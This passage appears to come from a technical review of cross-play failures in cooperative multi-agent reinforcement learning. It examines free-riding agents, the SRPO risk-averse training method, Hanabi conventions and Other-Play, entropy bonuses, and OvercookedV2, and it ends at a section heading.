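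In *Lazy Agents*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023) studied games with sparse rewards, which arrive only occasionally, for example at the end of a long task. An agent in such a game gets little feedback on whether it is helping. They found that lazy agents harm learning because the team explores less and makes worse use of what it has already found. They define a fully lazy agent by the causal effect of its actions on "external states", the parts of the environment outside the agents themselves. Unlike δ, this definition works in a game without private costs.

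### What could explain the pattern in Tag

The earlier work makes it plausible that one chaser in Tag does very little, even though it gains nothing by saving effort. But a checkerboard could also appear if both chasers are useful. For example, one chaser might drive the runner towards an obstacle while the other waits there to cut it off. A driver and a blocker from different runs might then do well together, while two drivers or two blockers would do badly because one of the roles is missing.

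The number of dark cells would help distinguish these explanations. If one chaser in each pair is idle, about a quarter of the IPPO cells should be dark, because two active chasers can still catch the runner and Tag doesn't penalize them for colliding. If the chasers have learned to drive and block, about half of the cells should be dark. If each pair has developed its own habits, or if an unfamiliar partner leads an agent into situations it never saw in training, the dark cells needn't depend on the agents' roles.

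Liu and colleagues' definition suggests a more direct test. A tester could replace one chaser's actions with random ones and check whether the runner takes a different path. The path would barely change if that chaser had been idle but would change a lot if it had been blocking the runner, so a blocker wouldn't count as lazy even if it rarely touched the runner.

The mixed quarters of the matrix provide some support for free-riding. Qu and colleagues report that SRPO chasers had higher and more stable scores with unfamiliar partners, including the IPPO agents that the researchers describe as free-riding. The SRPO chasers had never trained with these agents, so the two groups could not have developed shared conventions. If a free-rider does badly with another free-rider but well with an SRPO chaser, lack of effort is a simpler explanation than mismatched conventions. However, SRPO trains agents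 to tolerate departures from their partner's usual behaviour, which could also help them cope with unfamiliar conventions.

Direct evidence of free-riding is missing for both games. Qu and colleagues don't report how often each agent moved, how many onions each one delivered or which chaser touched the runner. For the gridworld, they present the checkerboard itself as the evidence that one agent in each pair free-rides. This is a reasonable inference, because an agent there avoids the movement penalty by staying still, and the pattern fits. But the environment has to calculate each agent's movement penalties to score it, so δ would have been easy to report for all 30 pairs. In Tag, the inference rests on the pattern and on how SRPO agents behave, so division of labour remains a possible explanation.

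### One laboratory and one baseline

Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with only one established training method in these games, IPPO, which they chose because it is widely used and scales to large problems. Their results don't show whether other methods produce the same pattern. Value decomposition would be an informative comparison, since its designers built it to prevent lazy agents. But it is built for a single team reward, so experimenters would have to decide how to handle the private costs in the gridworld.

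No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment. The nearest related result is in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of another algorithm based on strategic risk aversion. The agents were competitive in self-play and much more robust in cross-play than agents trained to find a standard (Nash) equilibrium. This supports the case for risk aversion but doesn't confirm that free-riding caused the checkerboard. The result isn't independent either, because Eric Mazumdar co-wrote both papers. Qu and colleagues have promised to release their code on publication, which would let others rerun the pairs and count each agent's moves.

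## Training against a partner who may stop working

Without a record of how hard each agent worked, the best evidence that free-riding causes the checkerboard comes from preventing free-riding. If pairs of free-riders produce the dark cells, a training method that stops agents from free-riding should remove those cells. Qu and colleagues designed SRPO to do this by training each agent with a partner that may contribute less than usual. But this training can also change agents in other ways, which might raise cross-play scores too.

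### Strategic risk aversion

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises an agent's average payoff with its current partner. A strategically risk-averse agent maximises the payoff it would get if that partner behaved somewhat worse. Most earlier work on risk in multi-agent learning dealt with uncertainty about the environment, but here the risk comes from the partner's choices.

Let x be your strategy, meaning the probabilities with which you choose each action, and let y be your partner's. U(x, y) is your average payoff, including your private cost. Your risk-adjusted utility is

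U^τ(x, y) = min over p of [ U(x, p) + KL(p, y) / τ ]

You can read this as a game against an imaginary adversary who replaces your partner's strategy y with another strategy p that hurts you. The adversary incurs a penalty for moving away from y, and this penalty shrinks as τ, the degree of risk aversion, grows. When τ is close to 0, the penalty is so large that p stays at y, and you simply maximise your average payoff. You prepare for the worst possible partner when τ is very large.

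The charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of p(a) × log(p(a)/y(a)) over all actions a, where p describes the imagined partner and y your real one. If your real partner works 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.04 for an imagined partner who works 80% of the time and 0.51 for one who works 50% of the time. With τ = 1, the adversary gains from replacing your partner with the 50% one only if that reduces your expected reward by more than 0.51. With τ = 10, the threshold falls to 0.051. The divergence is infinite if the imagined partner ever takes an action that your real partner never takes.

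Each player also gets the entropy bonus, which is ε times the entropy of its strategy. Entropy is zero for a player who always does the same thing and highest for one who picks every action equally often. Economists use the bonus to model people who usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. With two actions, each extra ε of payoff for one action multiplies the odds of choosing it by e, or about 2.7.

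In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), neither player can raise its own U^τ plus entropy bonus by changing its strategy alone. As τ and ε go to 0, the RQE becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, brought risk aversion and bounded rationality into multi-agent reinforcement learning because Nash equilibria can be intractable to compute. Their preprint, *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024), tested the idea on matching pennies and a cliff-walking game. Qu and colleagues then applied it to collaborative games.

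### The effect on a free-rider

In the two-action game, one collaborator is enough to earn both players 1, and collaborating costs 0.4. If you collaborate with probability x, a partner who stops working lowers the average shared reward from 1 to x. You lose 1 − x, so the adversary can do the most damage to a player who does nothing. The equilibrium has to satisfy two equations for each player:

odds of p = odds of y × e^(−τ(1 − x))

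odds of x = e^((0.6 − p) / ε)

Here p is the probability that the imagined partner collaborates, and y is the probability that the real partner does. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the agents start as the unequal pair that forms without risk aversion, in which the worker collaborates 88% of the time and the free-rider 20%. With τ = 1, the free-rider has to plan for a worker who collaborates 77% of the time instead of 88%. The worker has to plan for a free-rider who collaborates 18% of the time instead of 20%, which hardly matters. Idling becomes less attractive to the free-rider, so it works more. The worker can then work less, and the two strategies move closer together.

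Solving the equations for both players at once gives these results. The scores exclude the entropy bonus and are for play with the real partner, not the adversary. The cross-play scores assume workers and free-riders from different runs meet in equal proportions.

| τ | Worker collaborates | Free-rider collaborates | Difference in expected cost (δ) | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
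| 0 | 88% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 86% | 25% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 71% | 48% | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 61% | 61% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 79% | 79% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two unequal equilibria merge with the symmetric one at τ ≈ 0.83. The roles are still almost intact at τ = 0.4, and most of the change happens just before the merger. At τ = 1 the roles are gone. Qu and colleagues plot the same merger, which they call a pitchfork bifurcation, but they don't give the threshold's value in their text.

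Once the roles are removed, the trained pairs' score falls from 0.69 to 0.60 and recovers only to 0.64, because a pair with one reliable worker wastes less effort than a pair in which both sometimes work. The cross-play score rises throughout.

Risk aversion only works here because the entropy bonus keeps the worker slightly unreliable. If ε were 0 and the worker always collaborated, the KL penalty for assigning any probability to the worker stopping would be infinite. The adversary therefore couldn't assign any, and the free-rider would keep idling however large τ was.

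### How much the theorem guarantees

Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions. There is a constant C, which depends on the rewards, the costs and ε, such that if τ > C/δ², no equilibrium has a degree of free-riding (the difference in expected costs) greater than δ.

They explain the result by pointing out that a free-rider's worst case is a partner who stops working, so a risk-averse player has to contribute something itself. The proof takes a different route, in four steps:

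1. The entropy bonus keeps the probability of every action above a minimum. With n actions and payoffs that span a range v, the minimum is e^(−v/ε)/n.
2. The KL charge therefore can't exceed K/τ for any imagined partner, where K = log n + v/ε. When τ is large, even the worst partner is cheap for the adversary, and each player's objective is within K/τ of its worst-case payoff plus the entropy bonus.
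3. The worst case doesn't depend on what the real partner does. Both players therefore have nearly the same objective, and the entropy bonus gives that objective a single best strategy, x*.
4. Both players must be close to x*, so they are close to each other, and so are their costs.

The fourth step contains a slip. The entropy bonus makes the objective curve downwards around x* at a rate set by ε, which gives (ε/2) × distance² ≤ K/τ. The distance is therefore at most √(2K/(ετ)), but the proof has √(2K/τ). When the missing ε is carried through, the explicit condition becomes

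τ > 2(ε log n + v)(c_max − c_min)² / (ε²δ²)

where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest private costs. The version of the paper dated 2 March 2026 has εδ² in the denominator instead of ε²δ². The theorem itself survives, because C may depend on ε in any way, but the required τ is 5 times higher when ε is 0.2 and 10 times higher when it is 0.1.

The guarantee is very loose under either formula. In the two-action game, v is 1.4 and the costs differ by 0.4. Without any risk aversion, the amount of free-riding, δ, is 0.28. Guaranteeing that δ is no higher than this takes a τ of about 31 by the printed formula and 157 by the corrected one. In fact, free-riding disappears completely at a τ of 0.83, almost 190 times lower than the corrected figure. The theorem shows that enough risk aversion always works in games of this kind, but it doesn't help in choosing τ for an experiment.

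### Equal effort and more effort

A δ of 0 means both players make the same effort, which could be none. Whether risk aversion makes them work more depends on whether a player's effort becomes more or less valuable when their partner slacks off.

Qu and colleagues prove that risk aversion raises effort in one class of games, where actions are continuous, the shared reward is a quadratic function of the players' total contribution, and private costs are also quadratic. The two robots that push an object to a target are an example. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed, although both would be better off if each supplied two fifths. With risk aversion, each supplies a fraction 1/(3 − τε/2) on average. (The main text has 3 − τε, which doesn't match the derivation in the appendix.) Their net payoff is highest at τε = 1, where each supplies exactly two fifths. Beyond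 that, the shared reward keeps rising, but by less than the cost of the extra effort, and at τε = 2 the perceived risk becomes infinite. Qu and colleagues call this a "free-lunch" theorem because some robustness comes with a better payoff. But the theorem guarantees only a higher shared reward, not a higher net payoff, and neither the gridworld nor Tag belongs to this class of games.

Risk aversion has the opposite effect when the task needs both players. If the two-action game gives the reward of 1 only when both collaborate, with the cost still at 0.4 and ε at 0.2, it becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters catch the stag only if all of them take part. Without risk aversion, each player collaborates 94% of the time and averages 0.50. With τ = 1, which is enough to prevent free-riding in the original game, the only equilibrium has each player collaborating 34% of the time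 and averaging about −0.02. Each player now has a reason to stop working because the partner might stop. The degree of free-riding is 0 both with and without risk aversion.

*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) reports a similar failure in simulated agents. The agents played a stag hunt for 200 episodes with partners whose behaviour contained 0%, 20% or 40% noise. At 40% noise, cooperation among risk-averse agents collapsed, while risk-neutral agents still chose the stag more than 90% of the time.

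The gridworld is closer to the original two-action game because an idle partner leaves more onions for the other cook. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other across a counter, the same training might produce two idle cooks.

### How SRPO works

In a game that lasts many steps, finding the worst partner exactly would mean solving a large optimisation problem every time the agent's policy changed. SRPO approximates the adversary with a second neural network that learns alongside the agent. A pair of agents therefore needs four policy networks, because each agent has its own adversary, which plays in the partner's seat. Each round of training goes through these steps for each agent:

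1. The agent plays with its adversary for a fixed number of steps.
2. A critic, which is a network that predicts future reward, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
3. The agent updates its policy as in IPPO, including the entropy bonus.
4. The adversary shifts its policy towards actions that lower the agent's score. It incurs a penalty of 1/τ times the KL divergence between its policy and the real partner's current policy.
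5. The critic corrects its predictions. The last three steps then repeat several times on the same batch of games.

The KL penalty limits how far the adversary's policy can drift from the partner's. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues explain in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that without such a limit, naive adversarial training in cooperative games gives agents an incentive to sabotage themselves, which blocks the task and halts learning. In the gridworld, an unconstrained adversary could keep standing in front of the pot, and the cook would learn only that fetching onions is pointless. The limit also shifts during training because the partner's policy keeps changing. Early on, when both policies are close to random, an adversary can stop working and incur little penalty, and this is probably also when pairs would otherwise settle into roles.

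The real partner affects an agent's training only through the leash. The two agents in an SRPO run never play each other while collecting experience, so even their self-play score comes from a pairing that is partly new to both. A small gap between self-play and cross-play is therefore less impressive for SRPO than for IPPO, whose agents practise together throughout, and it is fairer to compare the cross-play scores themselves.

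Qu and colleagues gave SRPO and IPPO the same number of interactions with the environment, so SRPO had no advantage in the amount of training. Each SRPO agent probably had less practice than an IPPO agent, because a game in IPPO provides experience for both agents, while a game in SRPO provides it for one agent and an adversary.

### What happened to the checkerboard

In the Overcooked gridworld, Qu and colleagues trained SRPO agents with τ = 10 and ε = 0.1. The checkerboard disappeared from the quarter of the matrix in which these agents played each other, and their scores hardly changed in cross-play.

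The paper attributes SRPO's higher training score to the effect described in its theorem about shared rewards. But the gridworld doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and a simpler explanation is that a second working cook collects onions that the first would have left.

In the gridworld, with ε fixed at 0.1, agents trained with small values of τ free-rode and cross-play was poor, as with IPPO, which corresponds to τ = 0. As τ increased, runs converged to "a consistent solution", free-riding disappeared and cross-play improved. The change appeared to happen at a threshold, as in the two-action game. SRPO beat IPPO for values of τ that differed by orders of magnitude, so its advantage is unlikely to come from lucky tuning.

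The thresholds in different games aren't comparable, though. If you double every payoff, you have to halve τ (and double ε) to get the same behaviour. A τ of 10 therefore has a much stronger effect in a game where an onion is worth 11 points than in one where the reward is 1.

In Tag, with τ = 10 and ε = 0.01, SRPO again did better than IPPO in cross-play but slightly worse in training. Varying τ gave similar results to those in the gridworld. The authors say the training score was lower because Tag's reward doesn't depend on a simple sum of contributions. The result would also fit the two-action game, where an unequal pair is efficient as long as the partners stay together.

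In the two-action game, raising the entropy bonus ε from 0.2 to 0.25 removes free-riding without any risk aversion, because the worker becomes too unreliable for the free-rider to depend on. In the gridworld and Tag, however, adjusting ε alone didn't give IPPO agents reliable cross-play.

One likely reason is that randomness has a different effect in a long game. A random player in the two-action game sometimes does the whole job and sometimes does none of it. A random cook takes an odd step now and then, but it still delivers onions over an episode, so its partner can rely on it. An adversary learns to combine its deviations, and can stand still long enough for the agent to lose a delivery. If this is right, agents need to train with partners that actually stop working, not just partners that make small random errors.

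### What else SRPO changes

The free-riding explanation predicts these results, and the ablation over τ is the strongest support for it so far. But SRPO could also have raised cross-play scores in ways that have little to do with effort.

Besides idling, an adversary in the gridworld can block the agent's path or take an onion the agent was heading for, as far as the leash allows. An agent trained this way practises with many kinds of awkward behaviour, so it might cope with a stranger's habits even if no agent in the experiment had ever free-ridden.

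Risk aversion can also reduce the number of equilibria. Gonzales and colleagues present a unique solution as an advantage of the risk-averse equilibrium. Uniqueness generally requires enough risk aversion and enough randomness. In the two-action game with ε = 0.2, there are three equilibria until τ reaches 0.83. When only one equilibrium remains, separate runs cannot settle on different ones. This removes incompatible conventions as well as incompatible roles, so the "consistent solution" in the ablation fits both explanations.

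In Tag, SRPO chasers also held up better against an unfamiliar runner, even though SRPO's adversary replaces a chaser's teammate and never the runner. One possible reason is that two active chasers can cover for each other, which would still be a benefit of removing free-riding. Another is that the chasers saw more varied chases in training.

Even in the two-action game, where free-riding is the only problem, both effects contribute to the gain in cross-play. The cross-play level rises from 0.57 to 0.60 as τ goes from 0 to the threshold, and then to 0.64 at τ = 10. More than half of the improvement therefore comes after free-riding has gone, as each player works more in case the other stops. The gap between self-play and cross-play, however, closes at the threshold and stays closed. An ablation that reported δ, the gap and the cross-play level for each τ could therefore show how much of the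 gain came with the change in roles.

The IPPO cells that pair a worker with a free-rider from another run could also be a useful comparison. If changing partners hurts SRPO pairs less than even these well-matched pairs, the SRPO agents have gained something besides a willingness to work.

A new experiment could separate the effects more cleanly by replacing the adversary with a partner that stands still in some training games and plays normally in the rest. This would make free-riding a poor strategy without exposing the agent to obstruction or strange habits. If it removed the checkerboard as thoroughly as SRPO does, free-riding would be enough to explain the pattern. If the agents all learned to work but still did badly with partners they hadn't trained with, most of SRPO's benefit would have to come from its more general robustness.

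## Hanabi: low cross-play caused by incompatible conventions

In the card game Hanabi, agents from different training runs can score close to zero together even though both do their share of the work. During training, each pair learns to use hints as a private code, and this code differs between runs.

### How a hint becomes a code

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing away, so that only the partner can see them. Together they build a stack for each colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for every card on the stacks. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

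- Play a card. If it isn't the next card for its colour's stack, the team loses one of three lives. The game ends when the team loses the third.
- Discard a card, which earns back a hint token.
- Spend one of the team's eight hint tokens to name a colour or a rank and point out every matching card in the partner's hand.

Hints are scarce. A pair that plays all 25 cards can discard at most 17 times, so it can give at most about 29 hints. A player usually needs to know both the colour and the rank to be sure that a card can be played, but a single hint gives only one of them.

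But the choice of hint can also carry information. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the first card from the left, whatever colour that card is. This works if both players know the code, but many other codes would work equally well, and training reinforces whichever one a pair happens to start using.

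In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measure how much players convey beyond the literal content of their hints. For each card played, they calculate the probability that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and then subtract the actual failure rate. They applied this measure to agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, which produces a series of levels. Level 1 agents learn to take their partner's past actions literally, and agents at each higher level infer more from them. The gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier than those played by level 1 agents, but failed less often.

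A positive gap can also come from a habit that a stranger could guess, such as preferring to hint at playable cards, so it doesn't prove that the players use an arbitrary code.

### Agents that misread each other

Hu and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2020. They started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was the strongest reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi at the time. One variant, SAD + AUX, also trains the network to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained SAD and SAD + AUX both with and without their own method, Other-Play. For each of these four combinations they trained 12 networks, using three seeds for each of four architectures.

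| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, but the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. In the SAD matrix, the agents do well when paired with themselves (the diagonal) and fail when paired with the other agents.

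To find out why cross-play scores were low, Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 self-play games for the SAD agent with the best cross-play score and for its worst partner, and tabulated how players responded to each hint. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other took that hint to mean "play your second card".

When these two play together, the hint makes the partner play a card that may well be unplayable. Three such mistakes end the game and, under strict scoring, reduce the score to 0. With the roles reversed, a player who should have played its second card discards its first, which may be the only 5 of its colour.

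Neither agent is idle. SAD trains one network to play both seats. If that network left all the work to its partner, two copies of it would score poorly together, but they score about 24 out of 25. Hanabi also has no individual penalty for acting, so an agent gains nothing by doing less.

### How Other-Play works

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a toy game. Alice sees a pet, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the pet. Either player can end the game for 1 point.

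Self-play leads to a code in which "on" means cat and "off" means dog, or to the reverse. Either code earns 10 points. If Alice and Bob come from runs with different codes, Bob is wrong every time and they lose 10 points.

Other-Play prevents this by changing the names that the agents see during training:

1. The designers list the game's symmetries, which are the ways of renaming things that leave the game unchanged. Here, they can swap "cat" and "dog".
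2. At the start of each game, the computer randomly decides for each agent whether to swap its names. Alice's and Bob's names therefore agree in half of the games.
3. Each agent sees and acts through its own names. If Alice's are swapped, her network receives "dog" when the pet is a cat. If Bob's are swapped, his guess of "dog" counts as "cat".
4. The agents learn from the resulting scores as usual.

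A code now earns 10 when the names agree and −10 when they don't, an average of 0. Showing Bob the pet always earns 10 − 3 = 7, because Bob sees the pet and names it from the same set of names. Training therefore favours showing the pet. The pair scores 3 points less in self-play, but the strategy works with a partner from any other run that also learned to show the pet.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours, which can be arranged in 120 ways. One agent's hint about the fifth colour can reach its partner as a hint about any of the five, so a convention such as "fifth colour means discard your first card" stops working. The hint's literal content survives because it still identifies cards that share a colour.

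Shuffling colours leaves some codes intact too. Ranks aren't interchangeable, since players must stack them in order and there are more 1s than 5s, so codes based on ranks remain. Codes that treat all colours alike also remain. For example, the worst partner among the SAD + Other-Play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but those with larger networks developed different strategies.

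The AUX task alone, without any shuffling, raised cross-play scores slightly more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to act on literal information and confident predictions. Combining the task with Other-Play gave the best result.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that several incompatible policies can tie for the highest Other-Play score, and that the method doesn't choose between them consistently. This refuted Hu and colleagues' claim that Other-Play is the best training rule for designers who can't agree on labels in advance. Treutlein and colleagues proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but they didn't consider this a real solution because zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking. Other-Play also requires designers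 to know the symmetries beforehand. Wolski and colleagues have since examined how well such methods hold up when implementation details change.

### Telling conventions from free-riding in a matrix

If every run develops its own convention, only the diagonal is bright, as with SAD. If the runs settle on a few shared conventions, some cells off the diagonal are also bright, and these form blocks when you list the runs by convention.

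But if there are two conventions and the runs happen to alternate between them, the matrix is a perfect checkerboard. Alternating cells alone therefore can't show that agents free-ride. What differs is which agents do well together:

| | One convention per run | Two shared conventions | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same convention or role, different runs | does not occur | high | fairly high for two workers, near zero for two free-riders |
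| Different conventions or roles | low | low | high |
| Matrix sorted by convention or role | bright diagonal | bright blocks along the diagonal | brightest blocks off the diagonal |

This suggests a check that needs only the scores, even if nobody recorded how much effort each agent made. Suppose two agents both do well with the same third agent. If conventions decide the scores, all three share a convention, so the first two should also do well together. If the third is a worker and the first two are free-riders, the first two will fail together.

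Agents can score well together even when their conventions differ. Hu and colleagues also trained two populations of four agents, in which each agent practised with the others in its population. Average scores were about 23.5 within a population and 20 between populations. The two populations used colour hints in very different ways, but they still scored well together because they seldom gave colour hints.

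Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that a drop in score also doesn't show which convention failed. They used the convention gap to find the situations in which agents relied most on unspoken meaning, then stopped the agents from playing cards in those situations. Blocking one situation lowered the score only slightly, because the agents partly conveyed the same meaning elsewhere. Blocking several at once lowered it by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77.

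The convention gap could also test for misunderstanding directly. If conventions are the problem, plays that look risky but usually succeed with a partner the agent trained with should fail much more often with an unfamiliar one. The gap would then shrink or turn negative in exactly the pairs that score badly.

### A larger entropy bonus

Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary IPPO can achieve excellent cross-play in Hanabi if the entropy bonus is large enough. They trained one network to play all the seats. After training, they had the agents always take their most probable action to remove the remaining randomness.

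| Players | Weight of the bonus | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

In these tests, every player in a team comes from a different run. The two-player score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a specialised version of Off-Belief Learning.

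The pet game shows why this can work. Suppose Alice happens to switch the light on for cats 51% of the time. Bob then gains slightly by guessing "cat" when the light is on, which gives Alice a reason to switch it on for cats more often, and a code develops. The entropy bonus rewards both of them for choosing more randomly. If it is large enough, it outweighs the small initial gain and prevents the code from developing. Showing Bob the pet doesn't depend on such an accident, so the agents can still learn to do it.

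Forkel and colleagues prove that every game with a fully shared reward has a threshold for the bonus, above which training always leads to the same policies. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate table entry for every situation, instead of a neural network. They extended the result to training with noisy steps in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew that part after finding a mistake.

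Compatible policies can still be bad. In the pet game, all runs became compatible at a bonus weight of about 8.1. That weight makes Bob so erratic that even when he can see the pet, he names it correctly only about 71% of the time. Showing him the pet still earns 3.7 points on average, more than the 1 point for bailing out. If the penalty for showing the pet is 8 points instead of 3, showing it averages −1.3 points, so Alice bails out, even though a reliable pair could have earned 2 points.

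The same method should fail in the lever game. When both players choose almost at random, each of the nine levers worth 1 point is slightly better than the one worth 0.9. The most probable lever is therefore one of those nine, and players from different runs again rarely match. Other-Play, by contrast, finds the 0.9 lever. In Yokai, another cooperative game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only with a bonus so large that the agents could hardly learn.

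Cross-play in Hanabi also depends on a parameter that controls how much the learner relies on its own predictions of future reward. With the bonus weight at 0.05, changing this parameter from 0.9 to 0.5 cut the two-player cross-play score from 24.48 to 7.94.

Most of these figures come from only four runs. For two players and a weight of 0.01, the paper reports cross-play of 15.45 in one comparison and 22.78 in another, apparently with the same settings. The benefit for two players could therefore be much smaller than the table suggests. With three or more players, the difference is too large to be explained by variation between random seeds.

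### Does entropy also cure free-riding?

Qu and colleagues accept that tuning the entropy bonus improves cross-play in Hanabi, but argue that it isn't a general solution because it failed in the gridworld and Tag.

Both findings can be right. The theorem covers only games in which all players have the same payoff, and the gridworld has private costs. Tag has a shared reward, but the theorem guarantees only that the agents will be compatible, not that they will catch the runner.

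An entropy bonus might still prevent free-riding. A slightly larger bonus was enough in the two-action game. In the standard version of Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play could keep improving up to a weight of 0.5, five times the highest they knew of in earlier work. They also removed the randomness before testing, a step that Qu and colleagues don't describe. A fairer test would repeat the gridworld experiment with larger weights and remove the randomness before testing.

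### SRPO in a smaller Hanabi

Qu and colleagues also tried SRPO on Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, where the maximum score is 9. In the four-player version, one network played for all the agents, and a single adversary network took over a randomly chosen seat during training.

They trained ten networks with SRPO and ten with IPPO. Each test team combined two networks, one in seats 1 and 2 and the other in seats 3 and 4. Every agent therefore had one familiar teammate, which made the test easier than Forkel and colleagues' four-player tests, where an agent plays with three strangers. IPPO's average score still fell drastically with new partners, and its scores varied more. SRPO's average fell less.

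Free-riding is unlikely to explain the low cross-play scores. One network played all four seats in training, so no separate policy could learn to free-ride. A network that never contributed would have scored zero when playing with copies of itself.

A network that could tell seats apart might still learn to work in some and idle in others, though Hanabi gives agents little reason to learn this, because they can't skip a turn and only the player who holds a card can play it. Suppose run A works only in seats 1 and 2, and run B works only in seats 3 and 4. Everyone works when A fills the first two seats and B fills the others, but nobody works if they trade places. The two mirror-image cells of the matrix would then have very different scores, which a tester could easily check.

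Qu and colleagues say that IPPO agents consistently produce the checkerboard across their environments. In four-player Hanabi, the pattern would more likely come from the training runs having produced a few different conventions than from free-riding. The Hanabi experiment is therefore evidence that SRPO helps with misunderstandings, but not that it removes free-riding.

The comparison also favors SRPO. Both methods used an entropy weight of 0.001, a tenth of the weight at which Forkel and colleagues' four-player teams scored 0.31. Both also used feedforward networks, which take only the latest observation as input. Forkel and colleagues found that such networks need a larger entropy bonus than networks with memory to become compatible. Qu and colleagues varied the bonus in Overcooked and Tag but not in Hanabi, so it remains unknown whether SRPO would beat IPPO with a weight of 0.05.

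It is also unclear how SRPO helps here. Its risk-aversion parameter τ was 0.01, a thousandth of the value in the other two games. If taken literally, this gives the adversary a penalty of 100 points per unit of divergence from its partner's policy, in a game with a maximum score of 9, so the adversary could hardly deviate from that policy. Perhaps even small differences in how the adversary used hints made elaborate codes less reliable. A table of responses to each hint, like the one Hu and colleagues made for SAD, would show whether SRPO agents rely less on private codes or have settled on more similar ones.

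## Overcooked with a shared reward only: low cross-play caused by unfamiliar situations

Two agents that both work hard and use no private code can still fail together, because each puts the other in situations it never practised. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains most of the low cross-play in the standard version of Overcooked.

In that version, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it. Each soup earns both of them 20 points. Moving and colliding carry no penalty, unlike in the gridworld where Qu and colleagues reported free-riding.

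A variant of the pet game in the same paper isolates the problem. Alice again sees a cat or a dog, but now she presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and names the pet. Any button lets him get it right, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. But in training Alice settles on particular buttons, and Bob learns only about their bulbs. When he is paired with an Alice from another run, she lights up bulbs he hasn't learned to interpret.

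Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents on this game. The agents did well in self-play but failed with new partners. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

### Five standard kitchens

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with IPPO in each of the five standard Overcooked layouts. The agents differed only in their seeds, and one network played both seats. Each cell of the cross-play matrix is an average over 500 episodes.

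| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Standard deviation of cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 72 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 70 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 57 |

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, agents score almost as well with a new partner as with their training partner. Gessler and colleagues attribute this to the small number of high-scoring strategies in these kitchens, which leads agents from different runs to behave alike and rarely put each other in unfamiliar situations. High cross-play scores here therefore don't show that the agents could handle such situations. Gessler and colleagues also tried out agents that another group had trained for Cramped Room. When a human player left plates on several counters, some agents stood still in a corner or kept putting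 down and picking up the same onion.

In the other three kitchens, the averages combine good and failed pairings. Some pairs in Coordination Ring do as well as pairs that trained together, while many deliver only a few soups. Gessler and colleagues suspect that the layout has two equally good strategies, which fits the results fairly well. If the ten runs split evenly between two strategies and mixed pairs scored nothing, average cross-play would be about 95, and the actual average is 96. The matrix for such a split could look like a checkerboard, as with two shared conventions in Hanabi.

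### Why free-riding can't explain Forced Coordination

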